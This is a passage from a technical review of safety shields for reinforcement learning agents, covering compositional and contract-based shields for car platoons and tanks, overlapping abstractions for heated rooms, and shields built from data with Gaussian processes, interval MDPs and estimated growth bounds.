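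The guarantees sometimes have to be stronger than the overall requirement. In the paper's other example, ten connected tanks in a chemical plant must not overflow, and the two tanks that supply consumers must not run dry. One of these two cannot meet peak demand from its outside supplier alone, so it also depends on the tanks upstream. Brorholt and colleagues therefore require that no tank run dry. The first three tanks can guarantee this without assumptions, and each later group relies on earlier ones. Computing the shields took less than a second, but the researchers had to find suitable guarantees by hand, which they call "an art".

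### Learning behind the shields

The platoon's agents have to learn to keep their distances short. Because the shields prevent collisions from behind, a car's behaviour affects only the cars that follow it. Brorholt and colleagues can therefore use what they call cascading learning, training the agents one at a time from the front. They measure performance by the sum of all distances over 100 seconds. The table converts this sum to an average distance, assuming one reading per agent per second.

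| Agents | Cost | Average distance | Shielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 71,871 | 80 m | Yes |
| Cascading learning, best result | 26,435 | 29 m | Yes |
| MAPPO, best result | 16,854 | at most 19 m | No |

MAPPO is a standard learning algorithm for several agents, here trained with a penalty for unsafe states. Its best policy drove very close to the car ahead, risking a crash, while many of its other policies had costs above 100,000 because of the penalties. The difference of 10 metres therefore does not simply measure the performance lost to safety. A single shielded policy that chose the actions of all nine cars did only slightly better than random actions, probably because it had too many combinations to learn.

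### What a free neighbour costs

Each shield has to allow for the car ahead braking as hard as it can at any moment. Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s. If the agent holds its speed for one second while the car ahead starts braking, the distance shrinks by 1 metre. If both then brake until they are reversing at 10 m/s, it shrinks by another 29 metres. The shield therefore allows the agent to hold its speed only if the distance is more than 30 metres, even if the car ahead never brakes. If the car ahead were guaranteed never to reverse, 20 metres would be enough.

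*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a minimal example of this loss. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe combination is for both to choose 1. A central shield can allow the other three combinations. If each agent has to be safe whatever the other does, neither may choose 1, so only one combination is left. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 can choose freely, so two combinations are allowed. Separate shields that don't communicate can never allow all three, because if each agent may choose 1, both may do so at once.

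The best promise depends on the reward, so Adalat and colleagues prepare several sets of promises, check each set in advance, and let the learning algorithm choose among them. The agents can then try different ways of coordinating without risking a violation.

### Promises that depend on each other

A promise never to reverse would make the platoon's shields more permissive, but it doesn't fit into an ordered chain. Car 2 can keep this promise safely only if car 3 doesn't reverse into it, and it still needs car 1 not to hit it from behind. Car 2 and each of its neighbours therefore rely on each other, so whatever order the designer chooses, some car has to rely on a later one.

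If each of two agents guarantees to stay safe forever as long as the other does, both can become unsafe at the same moment without violating either guarantee, because neither guarantee then applies. To avoid this circularity, each agent needs to guarantee that if all agents have been safe up to the current decision, it will stay safe until the next one. If the initial state is safe, it follows by induction that all agents stay safe.

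In continuous time there is no next moment, so this induction isn't directly available. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) points out that the circular argument can fail if small changes in the state can have disproportionately large effects on the motion. The following two equations are an example:

$$\dot x=\sqrt y,\qquad \dot y=\sqrt x,\qquad x(0)=y(0)=0.$$

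If $y$ stays at 0, so does $x$, and vice versa. But the equations also allow both to leave 0 together, with $x=y=t^2/4$. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) shows that ordinary promises are enough for components connected in a chain, and introduces a stronger kind for components connected in a loop.

Adalat and colleagues avoid the problem by checking all the promises together. Their program searches for a set of permitted actions for each agent such that every combination of these actions keeps every promise, now and at all later steps. The agents can then rely on each other in any pattern. But the check uses a model of the whole environment, so it doesn't reduce the state space as much as the platoon's local shields do.

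### Models that share variables

In their 2017 work on overlapping models, Meyer and colleagues apply step-by-step promises to grids. They build each small model on the assumption that all variables are within their safe ranges now, and its controller guarantees that the variables it controls will still be in range after one period. The model can also include variables that another controller is responsible for. Meyer and colleagues exclude outcomes in which one of these leaves its range, because the other controller has to prevent them. Variables that are not in the model can take any value within their safe ranges, and the other controllers can take any action.

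Meyer and colleagues prove that the small models together have a feedback refinement relation to the system, so the local controllers jointly keep it safe. A program never has to build the combined model. The platoon's models overlap in the same way, because car $i$'s model includes the speed of car $i+1$. Without that shared variable, no shield would exist, as the earlier example showed.

Their numerical example is a ring of rooms, each with its own heater. The temperature in room $i$ follows

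$$T_i^+=T_i+0.45\,(T_{i-1}+T_{i+1}-2T_i)+0.045\,(-1-T_i)+0.09\,(50-T_i)\,u_i,$$

where −1 °C is the outside temperature, 50 °C is the temperature of the heater and $u_i$ is its setting, from 0 to 0.6. The table compares a single model of four rooms with two ways of splitting it, using four heater settings. In the overlapping version, each room's model also includes the temperatures of both neighbouring rooms.

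| Intervals per room | Total cells | Single model | Overlapping models | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 625 | 525 safe cells, 5.5 s | None, 0.2 s | None, 0.07 s |
| 10 | 10,000 | 8,900 safe cells, 210 s | 8,710 safe cells, 0.56 s | None, 0.06 s |
| 20 | 160,000 | 145,180 safe cells, 5 h 6 min | 143,480 safe cells, 3.8 s | None, 0.44 s |

On the finest grid, the overlapping models keep almost 99 per cent of the single model's safe cells and take less than four seconds instead of five hours. They need 128,000 reachability calculations, compared with 41 million for the single model. But on the coarsest grid they find no safe cells, while the single model finds some.

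The separate models fail because a room's next temperature depends mostly on its neighbours. Room 4 has to stay between 20 and 22 °C, while one neighbour may be anywhere from 20 to 23 °C and the other from 17 to 22 °C. A model that leaves out their temperatures has to allow for a spread of $0.45\times(3+5)=3.6$ degrees in room 4's next temperature. That is wider than the room's permitted range, so no heater setting can guarantee that the room stays within it.

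Meyer and colleagues also tried 20 rooms, all with a range of 19 to 21 °C, ten intervals per room and five heater settings. A single grid would have $10^{20}$ cells. The overlapping models took 3 seconds and covered the whole safe set, while the separate models again gave no safe cells. The separate models came close this time, because the neighbours cause a spread of 1.8 degrees, which would just fit into the permitted 2 degrees with the right heater setting. With evenly spaced settings, 0.3 can let a room at 20 °C cool to 18.97 °C and 0.45 can heat it to 21.17 °C. By the same calculation, adding a setting of 0.35 would have let the separate models cover the whole safe set too.

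Sharing more variables never makes the combined model less precise, but each shared variable multiplies the size of a small grid by the number of intervals it is divided into. The local controller also has to measure that variable at run time. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether sharing more variables always gives a controller that is at least as permissive. They prove this only for cases where the models being merged or extended end up sharing no variables with each other, such as when a single model replaces all the small ones.

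## Systems without a known model: abstractions built from data

Every abstraction so far came from equations or from a simulator of a known model. For many machines, the designer has only records, each giving a state $s$, the agent's action $a$ and the next state $s'$. Even a small cell contains infinitely many states that no record covers, so the designer has to assume something about how the system behaves between recorded states, usually that it behaves smoothly. The safety guarantee holds only if this assumption is true, and even then only with a stated confidence, such as 99 per cent, because the data may be misleading.

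Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, build such a shield for systems of the form $s'=f(s,a)+v$, where the set of actions is finite, $f$ is unknown, and the random noise $v$ never exceeds a known bound.

### The learned model and its error

They estimate $f$ with a Gaussian process, a method that predicts a function's value at a new point from recorded values and attaches a standard deviation to the prediction. A kernel $\kappa(s,s')$ expresses how closely the values at two states should agree. Let $K$ contain the kernel values between all pairs of recorded states, $k(s)$ those between $s$ and the recorded states, and $Y$ the recorded outcomes for one state variable. With an assumed noise variance $\sigma_n^2$, the prediction and its variance are

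$$\mu(s)=k(s)^\top(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}Y,\qquad \sigma^2(s)=\kappa(s,s)-k(s)^\top(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}k(s).$$

Suppose we have one noise-free record and $\kappa(s,s)=1$. At a state whose kernel value with the recorded state is 0.9, the prediction is 0.9 times the recorded outcome and the standard deviation is 0.44. If the kernel value is 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.99, almost as large as the value of 1 without data.

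The standard deviation describes a function drawn at random, but $f$ is one fixed function. To bound the actual error, Reed and Lahijanian assume that $f$ has a norm of at most $B$ in the space of functions that the kernel generates. Rougher functions have larger norms, so $B$ acts as a smoothness constant. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\mu(s)-f(s,a)|\ \le\ \sigma(s)\sqrt{B^2-B_0^2}+\sqrt{\tfrac12\lambda(s)\ln\tfrac2\delta}.$$

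Here $B_0$ is a lower bound, obtained from the data, on the same norm, and $\lambda(s)$ grows with the noise. The first term covers how $f$ might vary between the records, and the second covers noise in the records.

Reed and Lahijanian use deep kernel learning, in which a neural network transforms the states before the kernel compares them. This makes predictions more accurate but weakens the argument for the error bound. The bound assumes the kernel is fixed in advance, but the network learns part of it from the same data later used for prediction. The constant $B$ also depends on the learned kernel, so it is very hard to derive from physical knowledge.

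### When the error leaves no safe action

The learning error adds to the spread that already comes from the width of the cell. Suppose a position $x$ must stay between −1 and 1, and the learned model for one control period is

$$x^+=1.2x+a,\qquad a\in\{-0.4,\,0,\,0.4\},$$

with an error of at most $e$ and no noise. A cell of width $w$ then spreads over an interval of width $1.2w+2e$.

With cells 0.5 wide, the only action that can be safe in the cell from 0.5 to 1 is −0.4, which leads to positions from $0.2-e$ to $0.8+e$. With an error of 0.15, the safety game keeps every cell. With an error of 0.25, the upper end is 1.05, so the game removes this cell and its mirror image. From the cell between 0 and 0.5, the system then has to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. Action 0 can lead to 0.85 and action −0.4 to −0.65, so the game removes the two middle cells as well.

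| Learning error | Safe cells, width 0.5 | Safe cells, width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4 of 4 | 20 of 20 |
| 0.25 | none | 14 of 20 |
| 0.35 | none | none |

A finer grid can compensate for only a limited amount of learning error $e$. To keep $x$ between $-b$ and $b$, the agent needs $1.2b-0.4+e\le b$ at the edge, so $b\le2-5e$. Near the middle, even the best of the three actions leaves some positions 0.2 from the centre, so the agent also needs $b\ge0.2+e$. Both conditions can hold only if $e\le0.3$. If the error is larger, the designer needs more data because smaller cells won't help.

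Jiang, Zhao and Coogan (2022), in *Safe Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Planning via Interval MDP Abstraction*, remove the cell's width from this sum. Part of the dynamics is known, and their controller can add any correction to the next state, so it cancels the known part and the learned estimate and steers toward the centre of a target cell. Only the learning error and the noise remain. A shield can't do this, because it has to evaluate the command the agent chose. But their way of collecting data suits a shielded agent. The program searches for cycles through the model that avoid violations, and favours those expected to reduce the uncertainty most.

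### Probabilities known only within a range

Reed and Lahijanian's abstraction also records how likely each transition is. A Markov decision process gives one probability for each successor of a state and action, whereas an interval Markov decision process gives a lower and an upper bound on that probability. An adversary then picks any probabilities within the bounds that add up to 1.

To find the bounds, the program divides the possible noise into parts and predicts the set of states that each part could take the cell to. It adds the part's probability to the lower bound for a target cell if the predicted set lies inside the target shrunk by the learning error, and to the upper bound if the set touches the target enlarged by that error. This is equivalent to enlarging the predicted set by the error. If noise with a total probability of 0.5 certainly leads to cell $C_1$ and the rest may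 lead to $C_1$ or $C_2$, then the probability of reaching $C_1$ is between 0.5 and 1, and the probability of reaching $C_2$ is between 0 and 0.5.

The shield must keep the probability of a violation below a threshold $p$. The algorithm starts with all actions and computes the highest probability of a violation that any choice of actions could cause, assuming the worst transition probabilities. It removes every action whose violation probability reaches $p$, restarts the calculation with the remaining actions, and stops when nothing changes. If no action in a state has a probability below $p$, the algorithm keeps the least dangerous one and reports the state as unverified.

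### Two test systems

Both tests use $p=0.05$. The first system has two variables, each between −2 and 2, and noise of at most 0.01. Reed and Lahijanian recorded 1,000 transitions per action, trained the network on all of them and used 100 for the predictions. Building the abstraction took about 16 minutes, and computing each shield took less than a second. They do not report the number of cells.

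One of Reed and Lahijanian's three scenarios has a rule that depends on where the agent has been. An agent that has been in a wet area must not enter the charging station until it has visited a drying area or three time steps have passed. For each scenario they simulated 1,000 steps from a million random starting states, and no shielded run broke the rules. In the wet scenario, the agent could still travel back and forth between its reward and the charger. This shows only that the shield leaves the task possible, though Reed and Lahijanian take it as a sign that the shield interferes as little as possible.

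The second system is an Earth-observing satellite in Basilisk, a simulator approved for flight use. Each minute the agent chooses one of 35 actions: turning to the sun, sending data, slowing the reaction wheels that turn the satellite, or photographing one of 32 targets. The model's six variables are battery charge, wheel speed, three rotation rates and the angle to the sun. Building the 51,450-cell abstraction from 125,000 records per action took 17 hours, and building the shield took less than five minutes.

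This shield guarantees safety only for the next two minutes. It found an action with this guarantee in 59.6 per cent of the cells and none in 20.4 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent are presumably already unsafe, for example because the battery is below a fifth of its charge. When Reed and Lahijanian required safety at all times, the algorithm found no safe action in any cell. They suspect the choice of variables is the cause, since the wheel speed in the model has no direction.

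Reed and Lahijanian then simulated 1,000 satellites for ten orbits each, with actions chosen at random. Every unshielded satellite failed well before the end, usually because it ran out of power, and every shielded one survived. The unshielded failures are unsurprising because a random agent turns to the sun only once in 35 decisions. The shielded satellites did far better than the guarantee, which allows a 5 per cent risk in each two-minute window and so would allow almost certain failure over ten low orbits (about 15 hours, or 900 decisions). The evidence for long-term safety is therefore statistical. By the calculation used for the bouncing ball, 1,000 safe runs put the failure rate below about 0.5 per cent for a random agent. They report no rewards and say that the interaction with trained agents needs more evidence.

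### Counting the risk once

The way the model handles the confidence level also makes permanent safety difficult. With $n$ variables, the formula for the upper bounds never gives less than $1-(1-\delta)^n$, even for a cell that the prediction rules out. In the worst case, every action therefore has this chance of leading directly to an unsafe cell. A violation then becomes certain over infinitely many steps, however small the chance is. The two-variable shields for permanent safety thus require $\delta$ to be zero, or so small that the algorithm's stopping rule ignores it.

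But the designer fits the model only once, so its error bound either holds in a cell or fails there, however often the system visits that cell. The designer can therefore count the risk once, by adding up the failure probabilities over all cells, actions and variables. The satellite needs about 10.8 million bounds, so a total risk of 1 per cent requires $\delta\approx9\times10^{-10}$ for each. The noise term merely doubles compared with $\delta=0.01$, because $\delta$ enters the error bound only through the square root of a logarithm. If all the bounds hold, the designer can treat the widened transitions as certain and solve the ordinary safety game.

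### Growth bounds from recorded trajectories

Kazemi, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis*, count the risk in this way. They keep the growth bound from the vehicle example but estimate it from trajectories. For each cell and action, they start $N$ trajectories at random points in the cell and look for the smallest bound of the form

$$\beta(r)=\Theta r+\theta$$

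that covers the distance of every sampled endpoint from the centre's endpoint, with a margin $\gamma$ to spare. The matrix $\Theta$ and the vector $\theta$ together have $q=n^2+n$ entries. The number of samples must satisfy

$$\sum_{i=0}^{q-1}\binom Ni\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\ \le\ \rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the permitted chance of failure for this cell and action.

With enough samples, the starting points that break the fitted bound make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the cell, except with probability $\rho$. So small a set cannot contain a large ball, which means that every such point has a point close by that obeys the bound. If the endpoints vary smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant $L$ (endpoints lie at most $L$ times as far apart as starting points), the violation can't grow by more than $\gamma$ over that short distance. The margin therefore covers the whole cell. Without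 disturbances and with cells $w$ wide in every dimension,

$$\gamma=4L\,\varepsilon^{1/n}\,w.$$

For a boost converter with 40,000 cells and two actions, Kazemi and colleagues used $\varepsilon=0.01$, a total risk of 1 per cent and 1,807 trajectories for each cell and action, or about 145 million in all. The computation took 22 minutes. With their estimate $L\approx0.99$, the margin is about 0.4 cell widths. Keeping the margin that small with six variables would require $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ and roughly 10,000 times as many trajectories per cell and action, because the samples must cover the cell in every dimension.

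They also measured the margin's effect on a power grid reduced to three variables, where the controller has to stop the frequency from falling too far after a sudden rise in demand. Their method covered 91 per cent of the cells that a controller based on the known equations covers, and no others. An earlier type of method, which has no margin and accepts that the model may be wrong on a small part of the state space, covered 97 per cent of those cells, but also 1,079 that the equation-based controller does not cover. In one of these, a permitted disturbance takes the system out of the region that the controller relies on.

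The fixed grid took three and a half days for this example. A second version compares pairs of trajectories instead of measuring from the centre, so the program can shrink the cells without estimating the bounds again. This version found a controller in 50 minutes.

### Infinite systems with uncertain probabilities

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove a more general result for systems whose probabilities are uncertain. In a robust Markov decision process, each state $s$ and action $a$ has a set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ of possible distributions over the next state, and an adversary picks one at every step. Intervals are a special case. The system may have infinitely many states, but a map $\alpha$ assigns them to finitely many abstract ones. For a distribution $D$ over next states, let $\alpha(D)$ be the resulting distribution over cells. States in the same cell must have the same safety labels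 and available actions, and also

$$\{\alpha(D)\mid D\in\mathcal P(s,a)\}=\{\alpha(D)\mid D\in\mathcal P(s',a)\}\quad\text{whenever }\alpha(s)=\alpha(s').$$

The water tank shows how strict this condition is. With the valve shut and any outflow from 0 to 1 litre possible, the adversary can produce every split of probability between bands 3 and 4 from any level in band 4, so the condition holds. If the outflow is instead uniformly distributed, the condition fails, because a tank at 4.1 litres falls into band 3 with probability 0.9 and one at 4.9 litres with probability 0.1. Sampling evenly across the band would give an estimate near 0.5, and more samples would narrow the interval around that value, which is wrong for most levels. A grid on a continuous system therefore needs probability ranges that cover every state in the cell, like those of Reed and Lahijanian.

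The shield gives the agent a violation budget, which starts at $p$. Let $b(C)$ be an upper bound on the probability of a violation from cell $C$ if the agent plays as safely as possible and the adversary does its worst. Together with an action, the agent assigns a budget $v(C')\ge b(C')$ to each possible next cell. With a current budget $y$, the shield allows any random choice of $a$ and $v$ for which

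$$\mathbb E_{(a,v)}\Big[\sup_{D\in\mathcal P(C,a)}\mathbb E_{C'\sim D}\,v(C')\Big]\le y.$$

Soundness means that every policy the shield allows keeps the probability of a violation on the infinite system at or below $p$. This holds because a violation has budget 1 and the expected budget never rises above its starting value. Realizability means that an agent that has obeyed the shield so far always has an allowed choice, whatever the adversary does. The budget is never below $b(C)$, so the safest action is always allowed.

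A budget also permits more behaviour than removing actions state by state does. Suppose $p$ is 5 per cent, and the agent passes two shortcuts in a row, each with a 3 per cent risk and a safe detour. Taking both would exceed $p$, so Reed and Lahijanian's algorithm removes the first shortcut, although taking only that one would stay within $p$. With a budget, the agent can take the first and still have about 2 per cent left, enough to take the second about two times in three. This example supports Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' description of the earlier shield as sound but overly conservative.

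Approximate optimality compares rewards. For every safe policy, the shield must allow one whose return is almost as high, whichever probabilities the adversary picks. If no run's total return exceeds $M$ in size, the loss is at most $2M\ell$, with

$$\ell=\frac{\|b-b^*\|}{\|b-b^*\|+p-b(C_0)},$$

where $b^*$ is the exact minimum risk, $\|b-b^*\|$ the largest error in $b$ and $C_0$ the starting cell. If $b$ is off by 0.001 and the starting cell has a risk of 0.01 against a threshold of 0.05, the loss is at most 5 per cent of $M$.

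This result requires some spare risk at the start and, more restrictively, that each sequence of cells and actions corresponds to only one sequence of real states. Suppose two equally likely states share a cell and the budget is 5 per cent. A policy that takes a 10 per cent risk in one state and none in the other is safe overall, but the shield cannot give the two states different budgets. In a continuous system, noise almost always means that many states share the same sequence of cells, so for grids the theorem guarantees soundness and realizability but usually not optimality.

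When the transition probabilities are unknown, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate an interval for each from counts. Counts alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible. If a transition never appears in 10,000 samples, and the permitted error is one in a million, its probability may still be 0.15 per cent, which gives it a 13 per cent chance of occurring at least once in 100 such steps. The designer must therefore know which transitions exist or assume a minimum probability for those that do. If that minimum is 1 per cent, the probability of missing a given transition in 1,000 samples is only 0.004 per cent.

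The experiments tested the shields on finite models, including versions of the game Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. For one version, the smallest sample size produced no shield. Otherwise the robust shields met their safety thresholds, and their rewards approached those of a shield built with known probabilities as the number of samples grew. Shields built from point estimates instead of intervals often missed the threshold when data were scarce. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so a single evaluation cannot measure a small risk.

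### A separate penalty for the grid

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, subtract the two sources of error from a probability instead of widening the successors. They assume that every transition probability is a weighted sum of $d$ known features $\phi$ of the state and action, with unknown weights. Least squares then gives an estimate of the probability of remaining safe, and the program uses the lower bound

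$$\hat\theta^\top\phi(s,a)-d\,L\,\eta-c\,\sigma(s,a).$$

The second term accounts for the real state being up to $\eta$ away from the nearest grid point. $L$ bounds how fast the features change. The third term accounts for the learning error.

The confidence level applies only to a candidate safe set chosen without using the data that certifies it. A search that repeatedly shrinks the set using the same data could end with a set that looks safe in that sample but isn't. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore search with one dataset and certify the result with fresh data, which they also withhold from the learning agent.

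One experiment tested the shield on a car that must build up momentum to climb a hill, using a grid of 200 positions by 30 velocities. With the shield, the number of training runs without a violation rose from 9 to 30 out of 30 for both learning algorithms. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 with one algorithm and fell from 23 to 20 with the other. These results provide little evidence about the theorem, because with the experiment's grid and 108 features, the grid penalty alone exceeds 10, and a penalty above 1 leaves no state that the theorem can certify. The shield therefore cannot have used the full theoretical penalties, and its confidence term contains a parameter set by hand. Thirty safe runs alone are consistent with a failure rate of up to 16 per cent.

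### When the smoothness constant is wrong

If the designer assumes half the true value of $B$, the part of the error bound that covers the gaps between records is too small by at least a factor of two. In the example with three actions, suppose the calculated error is 0.15 but the real error reaches 0.25. The shield then classifies all four cells as safe. Just below position 1, it allows action −0.4 because the calculated resulting position is at most 0.95, but the system may end at 1.05. A higher confidence level would not prevent this, because it accounts only for the chance of unrepresentative data and still relies on the assumed $B$.

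Data can show that a smoothness constant is too small, but cannot prove that it is large enough. $L$ is too small if the outcomes of two noise-free records lie further apart than it permits, and $B$ is too small if the lower bound $B_0$ exceeds it. But a sharp change between records can go undetected. Suppose the position in the example crosses an icy strip 0.01 wide. With 100 records at random positions between −1 and 1, the chance that all of them miss the strip is 61 per cent. With 1,000 records it falls below 1 per cent, but if the strip is a tenth as wide, it is again 61 per cent.

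Kazemi and colleagues estimate $L$ from data. They measure how strongly the endpoints of nearby trajectories diverge, take the largest value in each of many batches, and fit a distribution with an upper limit to these maxima. This is better than using the largest observed value, because the fitted limit can exceed it. But they acknowledge that the estimate is exact only as the number of samples goes to infinity. Behaviour in a strip that no sample touches doesn't affect the estimate. The stated 99 per cent confidence therefore holds only if the estimated $L$ is large enough.

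An assumed constant that is too large makes the shield more restrictive but not unsafe, so a designer can raise it until no shield exists. In the example with cells 0.5 wide, a shield exists for errors of up to 0.2, a third more than the calculated 0.15. On the finer grid, one exists for errors of up to nearly 0.3, but it covers fewer states. While the system runs, the shield can also compare every new state with the predicted range. A state outside that range proves that a bound has failed, sometimes before anything unsafe happens, as with the leaking water tank.
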